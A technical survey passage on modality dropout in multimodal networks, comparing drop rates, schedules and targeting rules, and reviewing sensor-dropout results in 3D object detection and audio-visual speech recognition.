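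**Keeping at least one stream.** With two streams and a drop probability of 40%, independent draws would leave 16% of the training examples with no stream, and the network would learn almost nothing from them. Zafar and colleagues restored the text whenever all the streams had been dropped, because text was their best single source. This slightly favours the text. With text and fault codes as the two streams, text is present in 84% of batches and the codes in 80%. Redrawing instead would treat both alike. Yang and Zhang didn't need such a rule, because their networks also received an identity code for each item, which they never dropped during training.

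**Leaving out the rescaling.** Ordinary dropout usually multiplies the surviving units by one over the keep probability during training, so that their average total matches the total when no units are dropped. Modality dropout usually omits this step. Yang and Zhang explain that the network also trains on the complete input, so that input needs no correction. Rescaling would also make the surviving stream stronger in training than it is when another sensor really fails.

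The linear model in the previous section dropped streams without rescaling. The best contribution of each stream was 0.526, so the complete prediction was 1.053 instead of the correct 1. With rescaling, the best contribution of each stream would be 0.474, and the complete prediction would be 0.947, which is too low by the same amount. The prediction from one stream would also be further from the correct answer.

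### How often to drop

Published drop probabilities are hard to compare because some apply to each stream and others to the whole example. A better comparison is the share of training inputs that keep all their streams.

| Study | Drop probability | Inputs that stay complete |
|---|---|---|
| Neverova and colleagues | 10% for each of four streams | 65.6% |
| *AffectVerse* | 15% in total, so 7.5% for each of two streams | 85% |
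| Zafar and colleagues | 20% for each of three streams | 51.2% |
| Yang and Zhang | 30% for each of two streams | 49% |
| Clinger | 48% in total, after a gradual rise | 52% |

*AffectVerse* directly tests how often to drop streams. Without dropping, the gap in score between complete inputs and inputs with a missing stream was 5.12 points. A drop probability of 0.30 reduced the gap to 0.66 points but lowered the score on complete inputs by 1.95 points. A probability of 0.15 reduced the gap by 63%, to about 1.9 points, and lowered the score on complete inputs by 0.57 points.

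However, a gap can shrink because the score on complete inputs falls. If all these figures are averages over the same benchmarks, the score with a missing stream can be calculated from them. The table shows each score relative to the score on complete inputs after training without dropping.

| Drop probability | Complete inputs | One stream missing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5.12 |
| 0.15 | −0.57 | −2.46 |
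| 0.30 | −1.95 | −2.61 |

Raising the rate from 0.15 to 0.30 therefore worsened performance on complete inputs and didn't improve it when streams were missing. The gap between the two shrank only because performance on complete inputs fell, so a builder would have no reason to choose 0.30 here.

Yang and Zhang's results show the same trap. They measured how often the shopper's actual next purchase was among the network's top ten suggestions. For beauty products, where 48% of the items had no description, the hit rate was very low to begin with:

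| Training | Complete data | No descriptions | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dropping | 0.72% | 0.31% | 43% |
| Drop probability 0.3 | 0.63% | 0.57% | 90% |
| Drop probability 0.5 | 0.56% | 0.48% | 86% |
| Dropping plus a loss for predicting one stream from the other | 0.52% | 0.51% | 98% |

The extra loss in the last row kept the largest share of its hit rate when descriptions were missing, and Yang and Zhang recommend it for simple networks with many missing descriptions. But plain dropping at 0.3 had a higher hit rate with and without descriptions. Dropping also lowered the hit rate on complete data by an eighth here, although they describe the reduction in their main experiments as essentially nil.

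A high drop rate does not always backfire. When Clinger raised the final drop probability from 48% to 80%, accuracy fell from 45.2% to 44.1% with both streams but rose from 33.7% to 35.1% with colour alone and from 35.7% to 37.3% with depth alone. Separate networks trained only on colour or only on depth scored 36.0% and 37.4%, respectively. By the fair test from the first section, the higher rate recovered most of the single-stream accuracy lost to joint training. Whether that gain justifies losing 1.1 points with both streams depends on how often a sensor fails.

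In the engine study, Zafar and colleagues used dropping for a different purpose, to improve diagnoses from complete data, because plain fusion did not consistently beat the written complaints alone. The complaints alone gave 65.3% accuracy, and adding sensor readings lowered it to 64.4%. Complaints and fault codes with dropping reached 68.8%, 3.5 points above complaints alone.

Most of the 3.5-point gain over text came from adding the fault codes. Text and fault codes scored 67.9% without dropping, and dropping added 0.9 points. With all three streams, dropping raised the score from 67.2% to 67.9%. Scores varied by 1.6 to 3.1 points across the five test splits, and even the 3.5-point gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). Dropping may bring a small benefit on complete inputs, but these results don't give a reason to expect one.

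Chumachenko and colleagues reported a larger benefit, and their best design improved by 5.6 points on complete inputs. But dropping with zeros improved only six of their nine designs and made the other three worse. A builder should judge dropping mainly by how well the network works when a stream is missing, and treat higher accuracy on complete inputs as a possible bonus.

### When to start dropping

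Clinger cites a common warning against dropping input streams as early as the first epoch, or pass through the data, when a network starts from random weights, because the encoders may receive too little gradient to learn their first useful features. Neverova and colleagues avoided this problem by pretraining every path.

Clinger compared three schedules on SUN RGB-D, a set of indoor colour and depth pictures with 4,845 training and 4,659 test examples in 19 categories. The constant schedule used a drop probability of 48% from the start. The delayed schedule waited 20 epochs and then raised the probability over the next 15. The rising schedule followed

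$$p(t) = p_{\max}\cdot\min\Big(1,\ \frac{t+1}{T}\Big),$$

where $t$ is the epoch, $p_{\max}$ is 0.48 and $T$ is 30. It therefore began at under 2% and reached its maximum well before the end of the 80 epochs. The table gives accuracy averaged over the categories.

| Schedule | Both streams | Colour only | Depth only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dropping | 43.5% | 15.0% | 14.4% |
| Constant | 43.2% | 32.9% | 33.7% |
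| Delayed | 43.8% | 33.7% | 36.5% |
| Rising | 45.2% | 33.7% | 35.7% |

Constant dropping did not ruin the training. It lowered accuracy by 0.3 points with both streams and more than doubled it with either one alone. But one counterexample doesn't refute the warning for other networks. Clinger attributes this result to LINet's unusual starting weights, which give both encoders a consistent gradient from the first update.

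The case for the rising schedule is weaker than it looks in the table. Clinger writes that every schedule improved on no dropping, but the constant one didn't. He gives a single score for each schedule, so the differences could partly reflect chance. When accuracy is averaged over pictures instead of categories, it was 49.2% without dropping and 49.4% with the rising schedule, so the gain shrinks from 1.7 points to 0.2. The constant schedule scored 47.2% on that measure. Still, a gradual rise takes no extra work to implement and did at least as well as the alternatives with both streams present, so it is a sensible default for a network without pretrained encoders.

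### Which stream to drop

The methods so far choose at random which stream to drop. Two studies from 2026 use opposing rules instead.

Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, drop the stream that the network uses most. Their two-armed robot receives pictures from three cameras, the electric currents in its motors and a written instruction. The network combines them by attention, which assigns a weight to each piece of input. The dependence on stream $m$ is its share of the total attention, and the rule picks the stream with the largest share:

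$$d_m = \frac{\text{attention to stream } m}{\text{attention to all streams}}, \qquad m^{\dagger} = \arg\max_m d_m.$$

At the next training step, each example loses stream $m^{\dagger}$ with probability $\rho$. This probability starts at 0, reaches 0.6 after a fifth of the training and returns to 0 over the last fifth. An additional loss term encourages an even spread of attention over the three streams.

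Kim and Riggan (2026), in *Quality-Aware Multimodal Fusion Reveals Implicit Identity in Valence-Arousal Features*, drop the less reliable stream more often. Their network uses video and sound to rate how positive and how intense a person's emotion is. A small extra network gives each stream of each example a quality score $q_m$ between 0 and 1, and the drop probability is

$$p_m = p_{\max} - (p_{\max}-p_{\min})\,q_m,$$

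with $p_{\min}=0.05$ and $p_{\max}=0.4$. A clear video with a score of 0.9 has an 8.5% chance of being dropped, and a noisy soundtrack with a score of 0.3 has a 29.5% chance. If both draws come out as "drop", the stream with the higher score stays.

When a robot or recogniser depends mostly on a good camera, Shikada and colleagues' rule removes the camera often to prepare the network for losing its best sensor. Kim and Riggan's rule deals with training recordings of uneven quality. It usually keeps the camera, because the network would learn little from a bad soundtrack alone.

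Shikada and colleagues tested a robot on six tasks, such as folding a towel and pulling out a plug, with five trials per task. In the harder condition, the network lost all camera images for a random 10% of the times it planned its next movements.

| Training | Successes, cameras working | Successes, pictures sometimes missing |
|---|---|---|
| No dropping | 14 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Targeted dropping with the attention term | 15 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
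| Random dropping without the attention term | 4 of 30 | Not tested |

The experiment does not show that targeting was responsible, because the random version also lacked the attention term, which had a strong effect by itself. Before any dropping began, that term had already brought the attention shares for language, vision and motor currents to 0.29, 0.37 and 0.34. Vision's share fell to 0.19 during dropping but recovered once dropping stopped, and all three shares ended training at their earlier values. In the randomly trained network, vision ended with 0.95 of the attention. This suggests that a dropping schedule that returns to zero can let over-reliance come back unless something else prevents it.

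The totals from 30 trials also don't show the large differences between tasks. The targeted network never closed a zipper, even with working cameras, while the network trained without dropping succeeded in three trials out of five. Less reliance on vision might make precise grasping harder, though Shikada and colleagues say they haven't established this.

Kim and Riggan ran a better-controlled comparison, with ten training runs for each version and three video encoders. Their score measures agreement with human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement.

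| Video encoder | No dropping | Fixed 20% | Quality-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViViT | 0.288 | 0.296 | 0.310 |
| VideoMAE | 0.373 | 0.382 | 0.397 |
| I3D | 0.242 | 0.278 | 0.288 |

The quality-dependent rule beat fixed dropping by 0.010 to 0.015, a small difference given that scores varied by 0.03 to 0.06 between runs. The reported significance tests compare each method only with no dropping. With one stream missing, the rule was better than fixed dropping in five of six comparisons. The exception was I3D without sound, where the rule scored 0.159 and fixed dropping scored 0.167.

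It is also unclear whether the quality scores caused the improvement. The two methods have the same average drop probability only if the average quality score is about 0.57, so the gain could come from a different drop rate. The scoring networks learn only through a separate mechanism, which multiplies each stream by its quality score. The results in the table come from a version without that mechanism, and Kim and Riggan do not explain how the scoring networks would then learn. If the networks did not learn, the rule was close to fixed dropping at a slightly higher rate.

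Their rule also does little to help when the dominant stream is missing. Even in the full system, which includes the multiplication, removing the video lowered the score from 0.308 to 0.032 with ViViT and from 0.394 to 0.052 with VideoMAE. Sound may carry little information about these ratings, but because the rule tends to protect the better stream, these results don't show whether the network could learn more from sound.

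Neither rule has shown a clear advantage over plain random dropping at a well-chosen rate. A simpler option is to give each stream its own fixed drop probability, with a higher one for the stream whose loss does the most harm.

### A recipe

Before choosing any settings, train one network on each stream alone and record its score. Then measure how much the fusion network depends on each stream. Clinger defines the contribution of stream $i$ as

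$$C_i = \text{accuracy with all streams} - \text{accuracy with stream } i \text{ blanked}.$$

A high contribution from one stream suggests that the network relies on it too much, and high contributions from all streams mean that the network fails whenever any of them is missing. LINet's contributions on its training data were about 75 and 80 points without dropping, and between 9 and 13 with dropping at 48%.

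This may not show at all in the score on complete inputs. When Clinger pretrained LINet on another set of indoor scenes, it scored 99.8% with both streams whether or not he used dropping. With depth alone, it scored 27.4% without dropping and 97.3% with it.

The defaults below are starting points, and the builder should change one at a time.

1. Fill the missing stream with zeros, and add a presence flag if zero is an ordinary reading. The fill value is wrong if the network gives confident, similar answers to very different inputs when the stream is absent.
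2. Remove the stream after its encoder and before the streams mix, and make the deployed software do the same. The place is wrong if the network passes when the test blanks the features but fails when someone unplugs the sensor.
3. Drop whole streams, with a separate draw for each example, and keep a dropped stream away for the whole clip. The unit is wrong if the network tolerates scattered gaps but fails when the entire stream disappears.
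4. Always keep at least one stream, and don't rescale the others. If the network does well with one stream in training but poorly with the same stream in use, check for leftover rescaling or distorted batch statistics.
5. Start with a drop probability of 10 to 20% per stream, then try half and double that rate. The rate is too low if single-stream scores stay far below those of the separate networks. It is too high if the scores on complete and incomplete inputs both fall.
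6. If the encoders have no pretraining, raise the rate from zero over the first third of training and then hold it. The rise is too abrupt if accuracy drops sharply when dropping begins. If dropping stops before the end, check whether over-reliance has returned.
7. Use the same probability for every stream at first. If one stream has a much larger contribution than the others, and the separate networks show that the others could do better, drop that stream more often.

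## Lidar, camera and radar dropout in 3D object detection

Dropping sensor inputs during training helps a car's detector only if the network can run with a sensor missing, and some well-known designs can't. The designs that can run this way vary widely in how well they detect objects from cameras alone, even when trained with the same drop schedule.

### Which detectors can run without lidar

Some detectors, such as TransFusion (2022), use lidar to propose objects and then refine the proposals with camera images. TransFusion creates an object query, a vector that represents one possible object, wherever the lidar features respond strongly. Without lidar, it has no queries to refine. *Cross Modal Transformer* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists a score of 65 mAP for TransFusion without cameras and no score without lidar. Modality dropout can't fix this, because a training example without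 lidar produces no queries for the network to learn from.

SparseFusion combines candidate objects from a camera detector and a lidar detector. *CrossRay3D* (2025) reports that SparseFusion cannot run if either sensor is completely missing.

Networks that combine the streams in a bird's-eye-view map avoid the problem. In BEVFusion, a name two research groups gave to similar detectors, the camera branch estimates each pixel's depth and projects its features onto the map. The lidar branch produces features for the same map, and the network concatenates the two sets. If the lidar fails, its features become zeros and the camera features remain.

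In Cross Modal Transformer (CMT), each query starts from a point in the space around the car, not from sensor data. The network turns the camera images and lidar data into a list of tokens, which are feature vectors that also encode a 3D position. A pixel has no single 3D position, so CMT encodes a series of points along its line of sight. The queries then use attention to collect information from the whole list. Without lidar, the list is shorter, but the queries work in the same way.

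These designs let a network run without lidar, but they don't make its detections accurate. In *Robust Multimodal 3D Object Detection via Modality-Agnostic Decoding and Proximity-based Modality Ensemble*, Cha, Joo and colleagues (2024) tested a reproduction of BEVFusion. Its mAP was 68.5 with lidar and cameras and 0.2 with cameras alone.

### Masked-modal training in CMT

Yan and colleagues trained CMT on nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each, recorded with six cameras, a 32-beam lidar and five radars. They used 700 scenes for training and 150 for validation, both labelled with 3D boxes every half second. All nuScenes scores below are percentages, and those that compare missing sensors come from the validation scenes.

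Masked-modal training is a form of modality dropout. The network receives only camera images in 25% of training cases, only lidar points in another 25%, and both in the remaining half, so the same weights have to handle all three conditions.

Without masked-modal training, CMT's mAP fell from 69.1 to 0 when the lidar was missing, even though all six cameras still worked. Its NDS was 7.3 rather than 0 because mAP makes up only half of that score. With masked-modal training, CMT reached 38.3 mAP from the cameras alone.

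The network had also relied too much on its cameras. Without them, it scored 48.7 mAP after ordinary training and 61.7 after masked-modal training. On complete inputs, masked-modal training raised mAP by 1.2 points and NDS by 0.3, although differences this small could come from chance.

In Yan and colleagues' table, NDS is 72.9 with both sensors, 68.1 with lidar alone and 44.7 with cameras alone. Losing the cameras therefore lowers NDS by 4.8 percentage points and losing the lidar lowers it by 28.2, which are 6.6% and 38.7% of the score with both sensors. Their text swaps the two losses and calls them percentages instead of percentage points.

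Losing one of the six cameras lowered NDS by only 0.7 points on average, and by 1.1 points when it was the front camera.

Yan and colleagues also trained BEVFusion with masked-modal training. It scored 68 mAP with both sensors, 63 with lidar alone and 32 with cameras alone. Dropping sensors during training therefore works for a bird's-eye-view detector too, but CMT scored 6 points higher than BEVFusion with cameras alone.

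### Making camera and lidar features alike

When one sensor fails, the later layers of a bird's-eye-view detector have to find objects using only the other sensor's features. This is harder if the two encoders represent the same car differently or place it at slightly different points on the map. *UniBEV* (Wang, Caesar and colleagues, 2023) therefore builds both sets of features by the same method.

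UniBEV divides the ground around the car into a grid of 200 by 200 cells and gives each cell a query. Each query has several reference points at different heights above its cell. The network projects these points into the camera images and onto the lidar features, and uses attention to collect the features around them. The camera and lidar encoders share the same queries but have separate attention layers. Unlike BEVFusion's camera encoder, UniBEV's doesn't have to estimate a distance for every pixel first.

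The two maps then have the same size, and UniBEV adds them with learned weights. For channel $i$, one of the 256 numbers that describe each cell, the weights are

$$w_L(i)=\frac{e^{a_L(i)}}{e^{a_L(i)}+e^{a_C(i)}},\qquad w_C(i)=1-w_L(i),$$

where training sets $a_L(i)$ for the lidar and $a_C(i)$ for the cameras. When a sensor is absent, its term drops out of the sum and the other sensor gets a weight of 1. Suppose a channel normally takes 70% of its value from the lidar and 30% from the cameras. Without lidar, it takes all of it from the cameras, so the later layers still receive a full set of features and no zeros.

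The weights stay fixed after training, however. A lidar that sends bad data keeps its 70%.

Wang and colleagues trained UniBEV with both sensors in half of the iterations, lidar alone in a quarter and cameras alone in a quarter. They retrained two competing detectors on the same schedule, BEVFusion and their own reimplementation of MetaBEV. The reimplementation has the same image and lidar backbones and detection head as UniBEV but estimates pixel distances as BEVFusion does. With cameras alone, UniBEV scored 35.0 mAP, MetaBEV 25.9 and BEVFusion 22.6, even though BEVFusion had a more powerful image backbone.

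UniBEV's encoders probably account for most of its lead. When Wang and colleagues concatenated the features instead of taking a weighted sum, the camera-only score fell only from 35.0 to 34.4. A plain average scored 35.1, so leaving out the learned weights makes very little difference.

When the half of training that used incomplete inputs contained no camera-only examples, the network scored 3.0 mAP from cameras alone, but when it contained no lidar-only examples, the network still scored 45.5 mAP from lidar alone. The likely reason is that fusion relies mostly on the more informative sensor, so the network learns to use lidar even from complete inputs but learns to use the cameras properly only when lidar is missing.

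Few camera-only examples are needed. When the network trained on cameras alone in 12.5% of all iterations, its camera-only score was 33.2, compared with 36.0 when the share was 50%. Camera-only examples even improved the lidar-only score, which was 55.9 when every incomplete example was lidar-only and 58.3 when a quarter of them were camera-only.

### A lost sensor against one that was never there

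Cha and colleagues ran the fair test described earlier on CMT, comparing a network trained on both lidar and cameras that then lost one of them with a network trained only on the other. Without lidar, the jointly trained network scored 38.3 mAP, compared with 40.6 for the camera-only network. Without cameras, it scored 61.7, compared with 62.4 for the lidar-only network.

The conclusion that CMT relies heavily on one sensor is true without masked-modal training, but with it the remaining gaps are small, at 2.3 and 0.7 points. CMT loses 32.0 points of mAP when the lidar fails, but the camera-only network also scores 29.7 points below the complete one, which leaves the gap of 2.3 points.

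Cha and colleagues close the remaining gap with modality-agnostic decoding, which they use in a detector called MEFormer. Their decoder, the part of the network in which queries collect information from tokens, runs three times on every training example. It receives the tokens from both sensors, then only those from the lidar, then only those from the cameras. Each run uses the same weights and starting queries, and has to find all the objects by itself. The total loss is

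$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{LC}+\mathcal{L}_{L}+\mathcal{L}_{C}.$$

This is the sum over all subsets of streams that Neverova and colleagues could only approximate by random dropping, except that it omits the empty subset. Two streams give only three non-empty subsets, and the encoders run just once, so the whole sum is practical to compute. The decoder is also trained on cameras alone for every example, compared with one in four under masked-modal training.

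MEFormer scored 42.5 mAP from cameras alone and 63.6 from lidar alone, beating the camera-only CMT by 1.9 points and the lidar-only CMT by 1.2. The comparison is reasonably fair, because MEFormer without its two extra decoder runs is identical to CMT. The decoder can run just once in use, so the higher scores add no running time.

The method helped much less when the lidar was damaged. With the lidar reduced from 32 beams to 4, modality-agnostic decoding raised mAP only from 54.9 to 55.0, compared with a gain of 1.0 point on complete inputs. MEFormer also has a module that compares the boxes from all three runs and favours those close to one another. Adding this module raised the 4-beam mAP to 55.9.

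*SB-BEVFusion*, which also trains on every example in all three forms, likewise improves results more when lidar is missing than when it is degraded. Without lidar, it scored 24.4 NDS, compared with 10.7 for ordinary BEVFusion. Under the most severe reduction in lidar beams tested, it scored 31.9, compared with 30.5.

### Scores on nuScenes

Each cell gives mAP and then NDS. A dash means that the networks in that row never used both sensors.

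| Tested by | Network and training | Both | Lidar only | Cameras only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | CMT, no dropping | 69.1 / 72.6 | 48.7 / 60.3 | 0.0 / 7.3 |
| | CMT, masked-modal | 70.3 / 72.9 | 61.7 / 68.1 | 38.3 / 44.7 |
| | CMT, separate network for each sensor | – | 62.4 / 68.6 | 40.6 / 46.0 |
| | BEVFusion, masked-modal | 68 / 72 | 63 / 68 | 32 / 40 |
| Cha and colleagues | MEFormer | 71.3 / 73.7 | 63.6 / 69.5 | 42.5 / 48.0 |
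| Wang and colleagues | BEVFusion, dropping | 58.7 / 65.3 | 49.1 / 60.6 | 22.6 / 29.6 |
| | MetaBEV, dropping | 62.5 / 67.5 | 57.8 / 65.2 | 25.9 / 33.6 |
| | UniBEV, dropping | 64.2 / 68.5 | 58.2 / 65.3 | 35.0 / 42.4 |
| | UniBEV, separate network for each sensor | – | 57.8 / 65.2 | 36.9 / 44.3 |
| *SB-BEVFusion* | BEVFusion, no dropping | 66.9 / 70.3 | 56.4 / 53.6 | 1.1 / 10.7 |
| | SB-BEVFusion | 67.4 / 69.7 | 64.5 / 69.6 | 20.0 / 24.4 |

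The CMT rows can be compared with one another and with MEFormer, which uses the same kind of encoders and a similar training schedule. MEFormer's scores leave out the box-comparing module, which Cha and colleagues switch off when a sensor is missing. With the module on and all sensors present, the scores are 71.5 and 73.9.

The four rows from Wang and colleagues aren't directly comparable with the others. They trained every network without data augmentation, the usual practice of artificially varying the training examples, and this lowered all the scores. Such choices can matter a lot, since MetaBEV's camera-only mAP is 25.9 in their reimplementation but Cha and colleagues list it as 39.0. So UniBEV's score of 35.0 doesn't show that it is worse than CMT, which scored 38.3.

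The last two rows are comparable only with each other. SB-BEVFusion started from a trained BEVFusion and kept the encoders frozen while the later layers trained for three epochs. This may explain its low camera-only score, because the camera encoder could not adapt to working alone. SB-BEVFusion does very well with lidar alone. A builder who already has a trained detector could add this step with little extra training.

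### Cameras with radar

Radar measures distance well, but the kind commonly used in cars doesn't measure height. Cameras show height but not distance. Hwang, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2022) combine the two in *CramNet* without making either the main sensor, because they regard a main sensor as a single point of failure.

CramNet first marks the camera pixels and radar readings that probably belong to road users. It places them as points in the same 3D space, labels each point with the sensor it came from, and detects objects from the combined points. It can also refine its estimate of a pixel's distance by testing several distances along the line of sight and giving more weight to those where the radar features match.

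Hwang and colleagues dropped either the camera or the radar in 20% of the training examples, with equal probability and never both. They trained and tested on RADIATE, which has three hours of labelled radar recordings made in sun, rain, fog and snow, and at night. The scores are average precision for boxes seen from above, so they aren't comparable with those from nuScenes. The table compares four places to apply this dropout.

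| What training removes | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.19 |
| Scattered feature values from either sensor | 57.00 |
| The whole input of one sensor | 55.78 |
| All the 3D points from one sensor | 58.64 |
| The features of one sensor's points, but not their positions | 61.23 |

Dropping the point features worked best, which supports the earlier advice to drop a stream after its encoder. Hwang and colleagues suggest that dropping features at that stage lets the encoders and the distance-matching step keep training on real data. But the matching step can't explain the results in this table, because the version that scored 61.23 didn't use it. With matching, dropping raised the score by only 1.9 points, from 60.20 to 62.07.

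These scores come from data with both sensors working, so they don't show which place is best when a sensor fails. Keeping the positions may even be a disadvantage in that case, because the network still receives the points where the camera detected something, which a dead camera would not supply.

Hwang and colleagues tested damaged input by adding random noise to the camera images. The network trained with sensor dropout scored 2 to 10 points higher than the one trained without it, though part of that gain was already present on clean images. The noise was very strong, with a standard deviation between 0.25 and 1 on pixel values from 0 to 1. At the upper end, so little of the image is left that the camera is nearly absent, and training with the camera sometimes missing should help.

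CramNet's results were less consistent in real weather. The full network beat its radar-only version in six of seven conditions, but in snow it scored 8.9 against the radar-only version's 15.8. Even after training with dropped inputs, the network did worse in snow with degraded camera images than with no camera.

### Radar and lidar intensity in a driving system

Mohta, Chou and colleagues at Uber's self-driving unit tested sensor dropout on more than three million frames of city driving in *Investigating the Effect of Sensor Modalities in Multi-Sensor Detection-Prediction Models* (2021). Their network uses a front camera, radar and lidar to detect vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists and predict where they will move over the next three seconds.

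They could not drop the lidar completely, because the network uses the positions of the lidar points to match features from different views. They dropped only its intensity, which is the strength of each returning pulse, and replaced it with the training average. To drop the camera or radar, they set its final features to zero. They dropped each input independently, with a probability of 20% for the camera, 20% for the radar and 10% for the lidar intensity.

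The table shows average precision when each of these inputs is missing. The last column gives the score of a network that never had that input.

| Missing input | Objects | No dropping | Dropping | Trained without this input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Cyclists | 68.9 | 71.2 | 72.4 |
| Radar | Vehicles | 81.2 | 85.3 | 85.8 |
| Lidar intensity | Cyclists | 63.7 | 72.2 | 71.6 |

Dropping inputs during training recovered most or all of the avoidable loss in these cases. Radar also helps the network judge speed. When radar was missing, the average error in the predicted position of vehicles was 41.3 cm for the network trained without dropping and 37.7 cm for the one trained with it. A network trained without radar had an error of 37.3 cm.

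Detection on complete inputs hardly changed, but the position error for vehicles rose from 36.0 to 36.8 cm. Raising the camera's drop probability made detection worse with all sensors and better without the camera. Mohta and colleagues found that zeroing the camera's features worked better than zeroing its image, both with and without the camera. They suggest this is because zeroed features bypass the camera encoder.

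### Brief failures and how the network learns of them

The experiments so far always leave the network some input, and on nuScenes they remove a sensor for the whole test. But a loose connection can interrupt a sensor briefly, and sometimes both sensors drop out at once. *ModalPatch* (Li, Ma and Li, 2026) handles these interruptions with an add-on that leaves the detector's weights unchanged.

ModalPatch stores the features of the last six frames from each sensor. When a sensor drops out, it predicts how the features have changed since the most recent frame and adds that change to that frame's features. It also estimates how uncertain the prediction is at each place, and gives uncertain places less weight when it uses one sensor's features to improve the other's. If a sensor is working, the detector uses its real features, so the scores on complete inputs stay the same.

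In the test, each sensor fails independently in each frame. At a drop rate of 50%, the detector has both sensors in a quarter of the frames and neither in another quarter. The table shows mAP at that rate.

| Detector | No failures | 50% failures | With ModalPatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 35.5 | 46.3 |
| BEVFusion | 68.7 | 27.7 | 31.4 |
| CMT | 70.1 | 27.2 | 44.2 |
| MEFormer | 71.5 | 27.9 | 44.1 |

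The large gains for CMT and MEFormer warrant some caution. Using CMT's released weights, Li and colleagues measured 0.26 mAP from cameras alone, whereas Yan and colleagues reported 38.3. Li and colleagues attribute the low score to CMT's reliance on lidar. But they also measured 60.0 from lidar alone, which is close to the 61.7 that masked-modal training gave and far from the 48.7 without it. The released weights therefore don't appear to come from a network trained without dropping inputs.

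The fill value is a more likely cause. Li and colleagues replaced a missing sensor with zeros in every detector except UniBEV, which handles absent inputs in its own way. If CMT learned to work with a shorter list of tokens, it would not have seen a full set of empty lidar tokens in training, and its queries could still attend heavily to them. UniBEV's single-sensor scores match its published ones almost exactly, while MEFormer did about as badly as CMT, although it scored 42.5 from cameras alone in its own paper. ModalPatch may therefore be partly repairing a mismatch between training and testing, so its 10.8-point gain for UniBEV is the better guide to what it adds.

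The test also provides little evidence about how ModalPatch handles a lidar that stays off. During an outage, ModalPatch stores its own predictions as if they were real features, so after six frames it has only predictions to work from. If a sensor has an independent 50% chance of failing in each frame, it is missing throughout only one in 64 six-frame stretches.

*MambaFusion* (2026), a detector trained with a drop probability of 15%, kept 85.2% of its mAP without cameras and 67.3% without lidar. CMT kept 87.8% and 54.5%. MambaFusion's higher share without lidar suggests that it uses its cameras better, but a share can also be high because the mAP with both sensors is low.

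Nearly all these methods assume that the missing sensor has already been identified. CMT needs this information to leave out the right tokens, UniBEV to give the other sensor its full weight, ModalPatch to use its predictions at the right time, and SB-BEVFusion to skip the fusion step and pass on the working sensor's features. A simple check for missing data would catch a broken cable, but not a camera that keeps sending the same picture or a lidar covered in mud, because both still deliver data.

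*SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026) trains the network to make this judgement itself. SARFusion has a camera branch, a lidar branch and a branch that uses both, and a small network called a router chooses one of them for each possible object. The router uses an estimate of the overall driving conditions and the features near the object. It can send a distant pedestrian with few lidar points to the camera branch and a nearby car in the same scene to the lidar branch.

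Zhao and colleagues train the router by damaging or dropping one sensor's input and teaching the router to choose the other sensor's branch. On complete nuScenes inputs, the detector scored 71.1 mAP, slightly above CMT's 70.3. The router needs no failure signal, but it learns to recognize an unreliable sensor only from the faults simulated in training, so it could easily choose the branch of a sensor that fails in a different way.

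## Audio-visual speech recognition and over-reliance on one stream

The two streams of an audio-visual speech recogniser are less equal than a car's sensors, because most of the information about the words is in the sound. In *Learning Audio-Visual Speech Representation by Masked Multimodal Cluster Prediction*, Shi, Hsu and colleagues (2022) reached a word error rate of 1.3% from sound alone and 26.9% from lip movements alone on a public set of TED talks. Some sounds, such as "p" and "b", look the same on the lips.

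Lip video improves speech recognition mainly in noise. For *On Robustness to Missing Video for Audiovisual Speech Recognition* (2023), Chang, Braga and colleagues trained recognisers on 100,000 hours of YouTube video and tested them on another 550 hours. With clean sound, the word error rate was 17.27% for a sound-only network and 17.37% for a network that used both streams. With a babble of other voices as loud as the speech (0 dB), the rates rose to 33.54% and 24.96%.

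Video often drops out in use. In an online meeting, people switch off their cameras or move out of view for a while, and a bad connection loses single frames. Without video, the recogniser should still do at least as well as a sound-only one, but some don't. Chang and colleagues cite a 2019 system by Makino and colleagues that had an error rate of 20.5% with video and 24.0% without it, compared with 21.5% for its sound-only counterpart.

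### Dropping the sound to teach lip-reading

Shi and colleagues used modality dropout to make a network use its weaker stream. Their system, AV-HuBERT, first learns from videos without transcripts. Training hides stretches of the sound and video, and the network predicts which group of similar speech sounds each hidden frame belongs to.

This task strongly favours sound, because the first set of groups is computed from the soundtrack. Simple sound features also match the phonetic content of speech much better than simple picture features do, scoring 21.5% against 1.6% on a measure of shared information. The network could therefore easily learn to solve the task by relying on sound.

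Shi and colleagues took two precautions. They reduced the sound encoder to a single linear layer, so that it could learn only simple features, and they dropped whole streams after the encoders. If $f^a$ and $f^v$ are the sound and video features of a clip, the later layers receive

$$
\begin{cases}
(f^a, f^v) & \text{with probability } p_m,\\
(f^a, 0) & \text{with probability } (1-p_m)\,p_a,\\
(0, f^v) & \text{with probability } (1-p_m)(1-p_a).
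\end{cases}
$$

Both probabilities were 0.5, so the network received both streams half the time, sound alone a quarter of the time and video alone a quarter of the time.

To measure the effect, they trained the network further on 30 hours of transcribed video, with zeros in place of the sound, and tested it on lip-reading. Dropping input streams lowered the error rate from 55.2% to 46.8% on the validation clips, but only from 57.0% to 55.3% on the test clips. The validation clips come from the same pool as the training clips, whereas the test speakers are all new. The smaller gain is therefore the safer estimate, since dropping may have helped mainly with speakers seen in training.

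How Shi and colleagues hid stretches of video affected test error about as much. Error was 57.9% when they filled the gaps with noise and 57.8% with a learned vector, compared with the 55.3% above when they used real frames from elsewhere in the same video. With real frames, the network had to recognize that plausible lip movements were the wrong ones, which it never has to do when the input is zeros. However, they did this to improve lip-reading and didn't test whether the trained network resists false video.

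### Dropping the video to survive its loss

Most other work drops the video, to prepare the recogniser for losing it. Chang and colleagues found that earlier papers tested this in incompatible ways, so they proposed a definition with two conditions. Let $M_{AV}$ be a network trained with video and $M_A$ the same network trained on sound alone. For every test $T$ in a chosen set,

$$\mathrm{WER}(M_{AV}, T) \le \mathrm{WER}(M_A, T),$$

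and whenever test $T_j$ provides more video than test $T_i$,

$$\mathrm{WER}(M_{AV}, T_j) \le \mathrm{WER}(M_{AV}, T_i).$$

Having video, in training or in use, must never make the results worse. Two results count as equal if either falls within the other's 95% confidence interval.

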